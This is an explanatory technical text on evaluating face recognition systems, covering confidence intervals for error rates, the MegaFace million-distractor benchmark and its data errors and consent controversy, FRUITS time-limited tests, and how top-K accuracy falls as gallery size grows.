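Fallahi and colleagues calculate uncertainty from the number of comparisons, without accounting for the number of people. For one set of brain recordings from 45 people, they report a false non-match rate of 4.80% with an uncertainty of 0.2% of that value. Yet adding a 46th person with a rate of 20% would raise the average by about 7% of its value. When they drew random samples of pairs from three face datasets, their measure closely matched the variation across samples. But this test can't show how the result would change with new people, because the pairs were drawn repeatedly from the same people. They describe their figures as a lower bound on the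 uncertainty.

### Resampling people

One remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the test data and recalculating the result for each. The middle 95% of these results form the interval. The bootstrap has to draw people, each with all their images, because drawing individual pairs would again wrongly treat the pairs as independent.

When researchers use all of LFW's mated pairs, more than half are of George W. Bush. A bootstrap that draws pairs includes about the same share of Bush pairs every time, so the TAR hardly varies. A bootstrap that draws people, with replacement, leaves Bush out of about 37% of resamples and includes him at least twice in about a quarter, so the spread in TAR reflects how much it depends on him.

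Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, compared several ways to calculate such intervals. For G people with equally many images, they give the variance of the measured FAR as:

Var(FAR) = [2V + 4(G − 2)C] / [G(G − 1)]

Here V is the variance, across pairs of people, in the share of their comparisons that are falsely accepted. C is the covariance between the shares for two pairs with one person in common, such as Ann with Bob and Ann with Carol. If sharing a person makes no difference, C is zero and the variance of the measured error rate shrinks with the number of pairs of people. Otherwise, that variance is about 4C/G in a large test and shrinks only with the number of people.

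Fogliato and his co-authors use this variance to calculate an effective number of comparisons, n* = FAR(1 − FAR)/Var(FAR), and put it into the Wilson formula in place of n. They never let n* fall below G/2, the number of pairs in which nobody appears twice.

They tested this adjusted interval and five others on artificial embeddings of 50 people with five images each. They generated the data up to 1,000 times and, because they knew the true error rates, could count how often each kind of 95% interval contained the true rate.

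| Method | How it treats the data | Result for FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Wilson | Counts every comparison as independent | Too narrow |
| Adjusted Wilson | Uses the effective number n* | About right throughout |
| Subsets bootstrap | Draws people and keeps every comparison that involves them | Too narrow |
| Two-level bootstrap | Does the same, then redraws individual comparisons | Too narrow |
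| Vertex bootstrap | Draws people and keeps only comparisons among them | About right at 1%, too wide at 0.1% |
| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | Gives each person a weight of 0 or 2 at random | About right at 1%, too wide at 0.1% |

The naive interval became less reliable with more people, because it narrows as the number of pairs grows, while the true uncertainty shrinks more slowly. In one example, the three methods that produce overly narrow intervals indicated a difference between two algorithms with exactly the same FAR.

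Face recognition researchers have often used the subsets bootstrap, which resamples people but keeps each sampled person's comparisons with people who were not sampled. It therefore varies only one side of each pair. The formulas that Fogliato and colleagues derive imply that, in a large test, its FAR intervals are about half as wide as they should be, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about two-thirds of the time.

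Every bootstrap method failed for mated pairs when rejections were very rare. Fifty people with five images each form 500 mated pairs, so a false non-match rate of 0.1% means an average of 0.5 errors. If the data contain no errors, every resample also has none, and the confidence interval has zero width.

Tests on MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 mugshots, gave broadly similar results. But when the true false non-match rate was 1%, every interval tested was too narrow, including the adjusted Wilson interval. Fogliato and his co-authors suggest that mugshots taken on the same day may share a camera and lighting, so even photos of different people are not fully independent. They still recommend the adjusted Wilson interval in general, with the vertex and double-or-nothing bootstraps as alternatives when there are many errors.

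They also offer a rule of thumb for planning a test. With ten images per person, the half-width of a 90% interval for the false non-match rate is about √(rate / 10G), where G is the number of people. With 1,000 people, that is 0.1 percentage points for a rate of 1% and 0.01 points for a rate of 0.01%, which is as large as the rate itself. Testing ten times as many people cuts the width to about a third, but using more than 10 to 15 images per person narrows it little.

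### Reporting an interval with a true accept rate

Sampling error in a TAR at a fixed FAR comes from both the mated scores and the threshold. Suppose someone tests the example system on 15 million independent non-mated pairs at a FAR of one in a million. The threshold then depends on the 15 highest scores, and the true FAR at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.65 in a million. This uncertainty in the threshold alone puts the TAR anywhere between about 87% and 91%. With 20,000 independent mated pairs, sampling error in the mated scores adds only about 0.4 percentage points either way.

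An interval that holds the threshold fixed would miss most of this uncertainty, so the procedure below recalculates the threshold for each bootstrap sample. It uses the double-or-nothing bootstrap, which amounts to keeping or dropping each person by a coin flip, since everyone kept has the same weight.

1. Report the number of people, the number of mated and non-mated comparisons, and the number of false accepts permitted. If fewer than 30 are permitted, use a looser FAR for the main result. More than 100 is safer, because each round below uses only about a quarter of the non-mated pairs.
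2. Flip a coin for each person. Keep the people who get heads, with all their images.
3. Set the threshold for the chosen FAR on the non-mated scores among those people, then calculate the TAR from their mated scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 1,000 times and sort the results. The 25th lowest and 25th highest are the ends of the 95% interval.
5. To compare two systems, use the same coin flips for both and calculate the interval for the difference between their TARs.
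6. If the system rejects fewer than about 30 mated pairs, use adjusted Wilson intervals instead. Find the interval for the FAR, calculate the interval for the TAR at the thresholds that correspond to its two ends, and report the lowest and highest limits. On MORPH, this method gave intervals that were wider than necessary.

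## Searching among a million distractors

By 2015, several systems had scored above 99% on LFW, which has only about 13,000 photographs, but some uses of face recognition involve searching millions. Researchers at the University of Washington therefore built MegaFace, whose gallery includes up to a million photographs of other people, called distractors.

NIST had already run searches of this size, with about 90% success among 1.6 million people, but it used visa photographs, mugshots and other controlled pictures. For *The MegaFace Benchmark*, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) wanted everyday photographs that any researcher could download. A few months earlier, *MegaFace* (Miller, Brossard and colleagues, 2015) had presented a first version of the test and also measured how well humans did with up to 10,000 distractors.

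### A million faces from Flickr

Most public collections of web photographs showed celebrities, and it is hard to find a million celebrities. But distractors can be anyone, named or not, except the people being searched for. The set should include as many different people as possible.

In 2014, Yahoo released 100 million photographs and videos from Flickr, its photo-sharing site, all under Creative Commons licences that permit some reuse. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues took the first photograph with a face larger than 50 × 50 pixels from each of about 500,000 Flickr accounts, then the second from each, and so on. If a photograph had several faces that large, they took them all, because people in the same picture are almost certainly different. Up to 20% of the detections could be false, so they collected extra candidates, 1,296,079 in all. They then ran a stricter detector and removed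 blurry faces, leaving 1,027,060.

MegaFace's often-quoted total of 690,572 people is an estimate. Nobody identified the people in the photographs, so the total counts faces that very probably belong to different people, based on the accounts and group photographs they came from. One person may appear in two accounts, and some of the other 336,488 faces probably show additional people. Errors in this count do little harm to the test. Later researchers discovered that a distractor does much more harm if it shows one of the people being searched for.

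The faces are more varied than LFW's. Over 197,000 are turned more than 40 degrees to one side, and about half are smaller than a typical LFW face.

### The search test

The people being searched for come from FaceScrub, a public dataset of about 100,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues randomly chose 40 women and 40 men from those with more than 50 photographs, then 50 photographs of each. For a given gallery size, the test works as follows:

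1. Draw the distractors at random from the Flickr faces.
2. Add one photograph of one celebrity.
3. Search this gallery with each of the celebrity's other 49 photographs, and record how high the right photograph ranks each time.
4. Replace the celebrity's gallery photograph with another of the 50 and search with the remaining 49, until each has been in the gallery once.
5. Repeat for all 80 celebrities.

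This makes 80 × 50 × 49 = 196,000 searches. The main result is top-1 accuracy, the share of searches that rank the right photograph first. The University of Washington instructs entrants to run the test with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 distractors.

Suppose a probe scores 0.60 with the right photograph. If the highest-scoring of 10 distractors reaches only 0.30, the search succeeds. Among a million distractors, one might score 0.63, and the search would fail even though the same two photographs of the celebrity still score 0.60.

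The test is closed-set. Each celebrity accounts for 2,450 searches, so no one can dominate the result as George W. Bush can in BLUFR.

A second set of probes, from FG-NET, tests recognition across ages. FG-NET has 975 photographs of 82 people, some taken more than 40 years apart. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) counts 1,002 images and gives the age range as 1 to 69. With an average of 12 photographs per person, FG-NET supplies far fewer searches than FaceScrub, and people with more photographs count for more in the score.

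Entrants ran their own networks on all the photographs and submitted the embeddings. The organisers then repeated the searches with three random sets of distractors for each gallery size. With 10 distractors, the three sets almost certainly have no faces in common. With a million, they are nearly identical, because all the sets are drawn from the same 1,027,060 faces and any two must share at least 972,940. The repeats therefore don't measure how much a score would change with a million new distractors. Some later papers didn't use all three sets. *Minimum Margin Loss for Deep Face Recognition* (2018), for example, reports results for a single set, the only one that the supplied code evaluated.

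### The first results

The challenge opened on 30 September 2015, and entrants had three weeks. More than 100 groups registered, but only five submitted in time. The organisers considered the test with 10 distractors comparable to LFW. Systems that exceeded 95% on that test scored roughly 35% to 75% with a million distractors. The table gives the top-1 accuracies that Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues measured with a million distractors.

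| System | Training photographs | FaceScrub | FG-NET |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTechLAB, large model | 18.4 million | 73.30% | 52.71% |
| FaceNet (Google) | over 500 million | 70.49% | 74.59% |
| FaceAll, normalised version | 839,000 | 64.80% | 25.02% |
| FaceAll | 839,000 | 63.97% | 26.15% |
| Barebones_FR | 365,000 | 59.36% | 12.31% |
| NTechLAB, small model | 494,000 | 58.20% | 29.16% |
| 3DiVi | 240,000 | 33.70% | 15.77% |

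These scores are now mainly of historical interest. At the time, they showed large differences between systems that had scored similarly with 10 distractors. The organisers also ran two older methods for comparison. Both fell below 10% with a million distractors, although one of them scores 70% on LFW.

NTechLAB's lead over FaceNet on FaceScrub is uncertain despite the 196,000 searches, because they cover only 80 celebrities. If accuracy varies between celebrities with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 80 of them has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the lead is only 2.8. FaceNet's 22-point lead on FG-NET is much harder to attribute to the choice of people.

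More training data generally helped. NTechLAB trained its large model on 37 times as many photographs as its small one, and the large model scored 15 points higher on FaceScrub and 24 points higher on FG-NET, though the two models may have differed in other ways. But FaceNet had far more training data than either and still didn't lead on FaceScrub. The University of Washington's press release *How well do facial recognition algorithms cope with a million strangers* (2016) mentions another exception, a Chinese system called SIAT MMLab that outperformed many others despite a smaller training set.

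FG-NET was difficult for nearly every system. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues broke the results down by age and found that systems did best when the person was a similar age in both photographs. In large galleries, systems also recognised adults more reliably than people under 20. The organisers suggested that training data might be the reason, since some groups had trained mainly on celebrities, while others may have had photographs from a wider range of ages.

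Differences in pose also mattered more in a large gallery. With 1,000 distractors, accuracy was very high and mostly independent of pose, but with a million, it depended strongly on whether the two faces pointed the same way, and frontal views were easiest. Turning the head lowers the score of a mated pair, which may still beat the scores of 1,000 strangers but is less likely to beat those of a million.

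### Why verification rates barely moved

The organisers also ran a verification test on the same embeddings. They compared all 4,000 FaceScrub photographs with the distractors, which gives 4 billion non-mated pairs with a million distractors. Top-1 accuracy had fallen as the gallery grew, but the true accept rate (TAR) at a fixed false accept rate (FAR) was almost the same with 10,000 distractors as with a million.

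This is because the FAR is a share of comparisons. If a probe falsely matches 100 of 1,000 distractors, it should match about 100,000 of a million similar ones, and the FAR is 10% in both cases. (The paper gives 10,000, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The threshold for a given FAR therefore stays about the same, and so does the TAR.

For the example system, a FAR of one in a million requires a threshold of 4.75, at which the TAR is 89%. About one search in 100 would include a stranger who reaches that threshold if there were 10,000 distractors, but with a million distractors, each search would include one such stranger on average. The TAR is 89% in both cases, but top-1 accuracy falls as the gallery grows because the highest score among the strangers tends to rise.

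At a FAR of 1%, a search among a million distractors would produce an average of 10,000 false matches. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues therefore considered only rates of about 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million meaningful at this scale.

### The same training data for everyone

Entrants in the first challenge could train on private collections, so a high score could reflect a better method or more data. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017), in *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition*, tried to separate the two with a second challenge, MF2. They released 4,753,320 Flickr photographs of an estimated 672,057 people and required entrants to train only on these. The searches used the same probe datasets but a million new distractors, from Flickr accounts that had supplied none of the training photographs.

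The training photographs had no name labels, so Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman used software to group similar faces within each Flickr account, assuming that no one appeared in more than one account. They kept only groups of at least three photographs.

The best system found the right FaceScrub photograph in 75.77% of searches, slightly above the first challenge's best result at the time, 75.13%. Some entrants' FaceScrub scores changed greatly from the first challenge to the second. 3DiVi rose from 33.7% to 57.0%, while SphereFace fell from 75.8% to 58.9%. Training data probably explains much of this, but the distractors had changed too. No entrant exceeded 38.3% on FG-NET.

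Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman noted that the best scores in both MegaFace challenges, and in a third large benchmark based on celebrity photographs, were all about 75%. They took this as evidence that recognition among millions of people was still unsolved. However, many of the apparent failures in at least the first challenge turned out to be errors in the data.

### Celebrities among the distractors

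Some of the Flickr photographs used as distractors show famous people. Deng and colleagues found 707 distractor faces that should have been excluded, including four of Alec Baldwin, one of the FaceScrub celebrities. They also found 605 faulty photographs in FaceScrub, some of which showed the wrong person.

A distractor that shows the probe celebrity can make a correct answer count as wrong. If the probe is a photograph of Baldwin, a good network will give high scores to both the Baldwin photograph that the organisers placed in the gallery and the one from Flickr. The search counts as a failure if the Flickr photograph scores higher.

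If the Flickr photograph is no easier or harder to match than the celebrity's other photographs, it will rank first in about half the searches, even with a network that never confuses two people. With k such photographs of the same celebrity, that network would rank the correct photograph first in 1/(k + 1) of the searches. Adding 24 stray photographs to the million, one each for 24 of the 80 celebrities, would lower its top-1 accuracy from 100% to 85%.

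Deng and colleagues replaced each faulty FaceScrub photograph with a correct one, which raised top-1 accuracy by about one percentage point. They left the 707 distractors in the gallery but added an extra number to the embeddings to set those faces apart from the rest, which raised accuracy by about 15 points. They also published both lists so that other researchers could make the same corrections.

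They then compared several ways of training the same network design on the same photographs. In the table, "softmax" is ordinary classification training, and the other three methods add a margin that separates different people more widely. TAR is measured at a FAR of one in a million.

| Training method | Top-1, original data | Top-1, cleaned data | TAR, original data | TAR, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
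| Softmax | 78.89% | 91.43% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| SphereFace | 82.95% | 97.43% | 97.66% | 97.66% |
| CosFace | 82.75% | 98.33% | 98.41% | 98.41% |
| ArcFace | 83.27% | 98.36% | 98.48% | 98.48% |

ArcFace's share of failed searches fell from 16.73% to 1.64%, so about nine-tenths of its apparent failures came from errors in the data.

The TARs did not change, probably because a few stray photographs matter less among 4 billion pairs. The 24 in the example would form 1,200 pairs wrongly labelled as non-mated (24 × 50). A FAR of one in a million allows about 4,000 false accepts, so the threshold would not have to rise much even if all 1,200 pairs scored very high.

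The cleaned data may still have errors. Seven annotators who knew the celebrities well double-checked the lists, but Deng and colleagues could not guarantee that every photograph belonged on them. If the annotators mistook a lookalike for the celebrity, they removed a legitimate distractor and made the test slightly easier. The team was also promoting its own method, ArcFace, although CosFace gained slightly more from the cleaning.

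The training data for the networks in the table also included many of the FaceScrub celebrities. Deng and colleagues removed 578 training identities that closely resembled people in FaceScrub, then retrained the networks. On the original test data, the softmax network's top-1 accuracy fell from 78.89% to 73.66%, while CosFace's fell only from 82.75% to 82.49%.

### Why original and cleaned scores don't mix

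No fixed correction converts an original score into a cleaned one, because the gain in the table ranges from 12.5 points for softmax to 15.6 for CosFace. The ranking also changes, with SphereFace slightly ahead of CosFace on the original data but almost a point behind on the cleaned data.

*MultiFace* (2021) separates results on the original data from those on the cleaned data in its main comparison. Ranking them together could be misleading. The network Multi-ArcFace has a top-1 accuracy of 80.93% on the original data, and AdaptiveFace has 95.02% on the cleaned data, but Multi-ArcFace has the higher TAR, at 97.16% against 95.61%. Cleaning hardly affects the TAR, so the 14-point gap in top-1 accuracy probably comes from the data rather than the networks.

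Companies' announcements need the same care. Biometric Update reported a record of 83.29% for Tencent's YouTu Lab, almost exactly ArcFace's score on the original data. It later reported an accuracy of over 93% for IntelliVision. A top-1 accuracy of 93% would be hard to reach on the original data by recognising faces alone, because the system would have to keep ranking the organisers' photograph of a celebrity above other genuine photographs of the same person.

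The results may also use different measures. Biometric Update's *Sogou biometric facial recognition algorithm hits high score in MegaFace Challenge* gives the leading result among more than 80 entries as 99.939%, but describes it as a true accept rate. If that is right, the result can't be compared with Tencent's or IntelliVision's figure.

### Consent, licences and withdrawal

Yahoo had not notified Flickr users that their photographs were in its collection. As a safeguard, it distributed links rather than copies, so a photograph would disappear from the collection if its owner deleted it or made it private. The University of Washington team removed that safeguard by downloading the photographs and distributing copies.

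In *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* (2019), The New York Times traced some of the photographs to the people who had taken them. One was a mother in Illinois who had posted pictures of her children in 2005. Her elder child, then 19, said researchers should have asked permission. MegaFace did not include names, but each photograph had a number linking it to the photographer's Flickr account. The university said it had included the link to honour the Creative Commons licences.

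Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace*, a page on the website Exposing.ai, disputes that the dataset met the licence terms. Of the 3.3 million pictures behind the MF2 training set, he found that all had licences requiring attribution, which he says neither the dataset nor the research based on it provided, and 69% had licences prohibiting commercial use. The university had asked people who downloaded the data to use it only for non-commercial research and education. Harvey argues that the line between commercial and non-commercial use is unclear, because companies entered the challenge and then advertised their scores.

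The main legal objection was based on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which prohibits private entities from collecting scans of a person's face geometry without consent. People can claim $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if it was reckless. The New York Times estimated that between 6,000 and 13,000 people from Illinois were in the database. A law professor told the newspaper that the law should cover the scans that recognition software makes from photographs, though it does not cover the photographs themselves. Other legal experts thought the companies' combined liability could exceed a billion dollars.

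The university replied that all uses of the photographs were lawful and that the Illinois law did not apply to it because it was a public institution. That answer did not cover the companies that had processed the faces. Amazon said its use complied with the law but would not explain how, and NTechLAB said it had deleted the data after the challenge. It was also unclear how the law applied to a company that processed Illinois photographs in another state or country.

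The university stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, saying that the challenge had ended and that the platform would be too much work to maintain. This was less than a year after the newspaper's investigation, but the university did not give the objections as a reason.

Researchers continued to use copies of MegaFace. *KappaFace* (2022), for example, reports top-1 accuracy on the cleaned version. Other researchers had built new datasets from MegaFace's photographs, including one for estimating age and one for recognising very small faces. People with copies can therefore still produce new MegaFace results, but other researchers can no longer get the data through official channels to check them.

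### What replaced it

By the time MegaFace closed, it no longer separated the best networks well, since several exceeded 98% on the cleaned data. *WebFace260M* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes MegaFace, LFW and IJB-C as almost saturated, and introduces a new benchmark with a very large training set and a test with time limits.

For training, they collected the names of 4 million celebrities and downloaded 260 million faces through Google's image search. Software then removed wrong and duplicate faces, leaving WebFace42M, the set of about 2 million people that Dai and colleagues used in their study of training overlap. The photographs again came from the web, so the question of consent remained open.

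The test set is much smaller, with 60,926 faces of 2,478 people. Zhu and colleagues had each annotator choose only celebrities they already knew, because even experts struggle to tell similar-looking strangers apart. This should reduce labelling errors like those in MegaFace. The annotators also used recognition networks to help find difficult photographs. As with Hadrian and Eclipse, the error rates therefore don't estimate how often a system would fail on ordinary pictures.

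The time limits are called FRUITS, for Face Recognition Under Inference Time conStraint. Most benchmarks place no limit on computing time, so an entrant can raise a score by combining several networks, which may be too slow for unlocking a phone or monitoring several cameras. Under FRUITS, the system must finish comparing a pair of images within a fixed time on one core of a specified Intel processor:

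| Track | Time limit | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITS-100 | 100 milliseconds | Mobile devices |
| FRUITS-500 | 500 milliseconds | Local surveillance systems |
| FRUITS-1000 | 1,000 milliseconds | Cloud servers |

The limit covers the whole process, from finding and aligning the faces to computing and comparing the embeddings. An earlier competition had instead limited the size of the network and the number of calculations. Zhu and colleagues considered this a poor substitute, because networks that do similar numbers of calculations can run at quite different speeds, and because the limits did not cover the time needed to find and align the face.

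Accuracy is measured by the false non-match rate (FNMR) at a fixed false match rate. The standard test compares every possible pair of 57,715 unmasked faces, which gives 1,006,295 mated (same-person) comparisons and about 1.66 billion non-mated ones. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a network trained on MS1MV2 rejected 9.88% of mated pairs, while the same design trained on WebFace42M rejected 2.98%. When one of the two faces wore a mask, the rates were 69.56% and 42.97%. More than 80 teams submitted over 1,000 entries to a 2021 competition on masked faces that used these rules.

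In the subtitle of the WebFace260M paper, "million-scale" refers to the number of people in the training data. FRUITS replaced MegaFace as a public competition, but it tests verification rather than searching for each probe among a million gallery faces.

Other tests come closer to MegaFace's searches. Deng and colleagues also used Trillion-Pairs, in which a system searches a gallery of 1.58 million images for the people in LFW. IJB-C also includes searches, but with far smaller galleries. NIST searches galleries of millions of people and keeps the images private, so developers submit their software for testing.

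## Top-K accuracy and how it depends on gallery size

MegaFace's main result, top-1 accuracy, counts a search as a failure even if the right person comes second among a million. That is too strict for the many uses in which a person reviews the highest-scoring candidates before anyone acts on them. Top-K accuracy with a larger K, such as 10 or 50, counts a search as a success if the right person is among the K highest-scoring candidates.

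### Ranks, ties and repeated people

A matching gallery entry has rank 1 if no other entry scores higher, rank 2 if one does, and so on. Top-K accuracy is the share of probes whose match has rank K or better. The cumulative match characteristic (CMC) curve shows this accuracy for every K.

Even a tiny gallery can leave the rank open to dispute. Suppose a probe shows Ann, and the gallery has five photographs:

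| Gallery photograph | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Ben, first photograph | 0.71 |
| Ben, second photograph | 0.66 |
| Ann | 0.58 |
| Cal | 0.58 |
| Dee | 0.31 |

Two photographs, both of Ben, score higher than Ann's, and Cal's ties with it. When the system ranks every photograph, Ann has rank 3 if the tie counts in her favour and rank 4 if it counts against her. When it keeps only each person's best score, the list has four people and her rank is 2 or 3. A top-2 test could therefore count this search as a success or a failure, depending on rules that papers often leave out.

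Ties matter little when scores have many decimal places, but the rule for counting them can reward a broken system. *The Relation between the ROC Curve and the CMC* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2006) counts a tie as a correct match in its formula for a gallery of two. Under that rule, a program that gave every pair of faces the same score would have a top-1 accuracy of 100%.

Top-K accuracy depends on how many photographs the gallery holds of each person. Extra photographs of the person being searched for give the system more chances to place that person high on the list, while extra photographs of other people add images that could rank above them. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) describes experiments that vary the number of people and the number of images per person separately. One series keeps the same 12,926 men and raises the number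 of mugshots of each from one to four, so the gallery grows from 12,926 to 51,704 images. A figure for "gallery size" is therefore ambiguous unless it is labelled as a count of people or of images.

Suppose we search the same gallery with four more probes, and their matches have ranks 1, 1, 1 and 2. With Ann at rank 4, top-1 accuracy is 60%, top-2 and top-3 accuracy are both 80%, and top-4 accuracy is 100%. The CMC curve plots these accuracies against K and never falls as K grows. It reaches 100% by the time K equals the gallery size, because every probe in a closed-set test has a match somewhere on the list.

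For the same reason, a top-K figure means little without the gallery size. From here on, N is the number of distractors, so a gallery with one matching entry has N + 1 entries. A program that put the entries in random order would have a top-K accuracy of K/(N + 1), or about K/N in a large gallery. Its top-10 accuracy would be 91% with 10 distractors and 0.1% with 10,000.

### The independence model

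A simple model predicts how accuracy falls as the gallery grows. Suppose a probe scores s with its match, and let F(s) be the probability that a randomly chosen distractor scores below s. If the scores are independent, two distractors both score below s with probability F(s)², and all N do so with probability:

P(rank 1, given s) = F(s)^N

F(s) is close to 1 for a good match, but F(s)^N can still be small when N is large. Since 1 − F(s) is the false accept rate (FAR) at a threshold of s, Bolle and colleagues call the mated score a "virtual threshold", which varies from search to search.

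For a longer list, the match succeeds if at most K − 1 distractors beat it. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution:

P(rank K or better, given s) = Σ C(N, j) [1 − F(s)]^j F(s)^(N − j), summed over j from 0 to K − 1

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j distractors out of N. The table applies both formulas to the example system, with a million distractors.

| Score of the match | Distractors expected to score higher | Chance of rank 1 | Chance of rank 10 or better |
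|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.7 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 4.25 | 10.7 | 0.002% | 38% |
| 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.3% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 75% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 99.9% | almost 100% |

To get the top-K accuracy, average these chances over all the mated scores. With f(s) as the density of mated scores, that is:

top-K accuracy = ∫ f(s) P(rank K or better, given s) ds

A researcher with real data can calculate the chance for each mated score in the test and take the mean.

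Top-K accuracy has to be averaged over the full range of mated scores. The example system's average mated score is 6, and a match with that score ranks first 99.9% of the time. But about 16% of matches score below 5, and those cause most of the failures, so the actual top-1 accuracy is 86.5%. Bolle and colleagues also give a shortcut that replaces all the mated scores with a single expected score. They intend it for a narrow spread of scores, and here it would miss nearly every failure.

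| Distractors | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 99.91% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.49% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 97.95% | 99.80% |
| 100,000 | 94.01% | 98.81% |
| 1,000,000 | 86.51% | 95.73% |

The top-10 accuracy with a million distractors is very close to the example system's true accept rate (TAR) at a FAR of 1 in 100,000, which is 95.86%. At that FAR, an average of ten distractors reach the threshold, so a match that clears it usually ranks in the top ten. Top-K accuracy with N distractors is roughly the TAR at a FAR of K/N. The approximation is worst for K = 1, where it gives 89.4% but the actual accuracy is 86.5%, because the highest distractor score varies more from search to search than the tenth highest.

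A gallery ten times as large therefore needs a list about ten times as long to give the same accuracy. The example system's top-100 accuracy with a million distractors is 98.87%, almost the same as its top-10 accuracy with 100,000.

### Predicting the CMC from verification scores

The model requires only the mated and non-mated scores from a verification test. Bolle and colleagues therefore argued that the CMC adds no information beyond the two verification error rates, provided that the system searches by comparing the probe with each entry and sorting the scores. When they compared a CMC calculated from the formula with one measured directly, the two differed by at most about two percentage points. That is closer agreement than many models achieve, but all the plotted accuracies were above 94%. Failure rates were therefore below 6%, and a two-point difference could be a third or more of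 the failures.

The assumption of independence is the weak point, because all the scores in a search share the same probe, and some probes are hard to match with anyone. Suppose a sharp probe scores 0.90 with its match and at most 0.70 with any stranger, while a blurred probe scores 0.50 with its match and at most 0.30 with any stranger. Both searches rank the right person first. But a threshold low enough to accept the blurred probe's match would also accept the sharp probe's most similar stranger, so the same scores give poor results in a verification test.

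Suppose half of the variance in the example system's scores came from the probe, which raised or lowered all the scores in a search together. The two bell curves and every TAR and FAR would stay the same. But top-1 accuracy with a million distractors would be 99.98% instead of 86.5%, because shifting every score in a search by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

Grother and Phillips (2004), in *Models of Large Population Recognition Performance*, had already suggested allowing for this by comparing each mated score with the non-mated scores from the same search, rather than with a pool of non-mated scores from the whole test. This compares a blurred probe's low mated score with its own non-mated scores, which are also low.

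Differences between people can also make searches worse than the model predicts. *Relating ROC and CMC Curves* (Ross, 2016) explains how DeCann and Ross demonstrated this by reassigning all the real mated and non-mated scores from a test to invented people. Some became "goats", with low mated scores, and some became "lambs", with high non-mated scores. The rest were "sheep", who caused few errors of either kind. The pool of scores stayed the same, so the ROC curve did too, but the rankings changed. In one illustration, the same ROC curve is compatible with a top-1 accuracy of either 82% or 55%.

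They applied the method to face scores from 240 people and gait (manner of walking) scores from 124 people. The AUC stayed at 0.999 for faces and 0.980 for gait, whatever the mix of sheep, goats and lambs. The table gives their summary measure of ranking accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

| Sheep, goats and lambs | Ranking accuracy for gait | Ranking accuracy for faces |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
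| 82%, 10%, 8% | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| 50%, 26%, 24% | 0.915 | 0.997 |
| 15%, 10%, 75% | 0.800 | 0.997 |

The face results hardly changed because the system separated nearly all pairs, leaving few errors to rearrange among only 240 people. Results could change more with a gallery of a million. The invented populations show what could happen rather than what is typical of real people. Ross sensibly recommends publishing both curves, because neither determines the other.

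An earlier paper by DeCann and Ross, *Can a “poor” verification system be a “good” identification system?*, concludes that it can, and that a good verification system can be poor at identification. In *On the Relation Between ROC and CMC*, Veldhuis and Raja instead model each person with their own distributions of mated and non-mated scores, and derive a formula that predicts a person's whole CMC from that person's ROC curve.

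### Lookalikes and people of the same group

The model also assumes that a small test can measure F accurately far out in its tail. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks so much like the person in the probe that comparing the two gives a score as high as a true match. With 1,000 distractors, such lookalikes would hardly affect accuracy, because only one search in 100 would include one. With a million distractors, each search would include about ten. The right person would then come first only about one time in ten, however good the system was at rejecting everyone else.

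Real lookalikes are spread unevenly over the gallery. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, point out that accuracy depends most directly on how many people in the gallery are from the same demographic group as the person in the probe. Doubling the number of men in the gallery makes searches for men less accurate but does not noticeably affect searches for women. A single CMC averages over these groups, so it can change with the mix of probes even if the gallery stays the same.

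Pose can have a similar effect. When Miller and colleagues replaced MegaFace's mixed distractors with faces seen only from the front, the accuracy of an older method called Joint Bayesian fell by about 5%. Their main explanation is that the probes were mostly frontal too, so frontal distractors resembled them more. FaceNet showed no significant difference.

Argueta and colleagues also measured how similar the best wrong match becomes as a gallery grows. They used an ArcFace network to search for up to eight men in galleries of mugshots of other Black men. The highest cosine similarity with a stranger averaged 0.18 among 500 images, 0.25 among 5,000 and 0.41 among about 24,000.

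The direction matches the model's prediction, but the second step is surprisingly large. With bell-shaped scores, the highest of 5,000 is about 0.64 standard deviations above the highest of 500, and increasing the gallery to 24,000 adds only about 0.38 more. In the experiment, the second step was more than twice as large as the first. With so few men, this may be partly chance. The largest gallery also came from a later version of the mugshot collection, so something other than its size may have changed.

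### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Researchers usually plot top-1 accuracy against the logarithm of gallery size, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same width. Argueta and colleagues cite a study by Vareto and colleagues in which accuracy fell roughly in a straight line on such a plot as the gallery grew from 1,000 to 64,000 people, meaning that each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

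The independence model can produce such a line, but only over part of the range. If the example system's mated scores averaged 4 instead of 6, its top-1 accuracy would be 76% with 1,000 distractors, 56% with 10,000 and 36% with 100,000, a drop of about 20 points for each tenfold increase. With the original average of 6, accuracy drops 0.4 points from 100 to 1,000 distractors but 7.5 points from 100,000 to a million, so the curve is almost flat near 100% and then bends downward.

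Extending a straight line from a small test is therefore risky. For the example system, extending the line through the results with 100 and 1,000 distractors gives a top-1 accuracy of about 98% with a million. A developer would expect fewer than 2% of searches to fail, but over 13% do.

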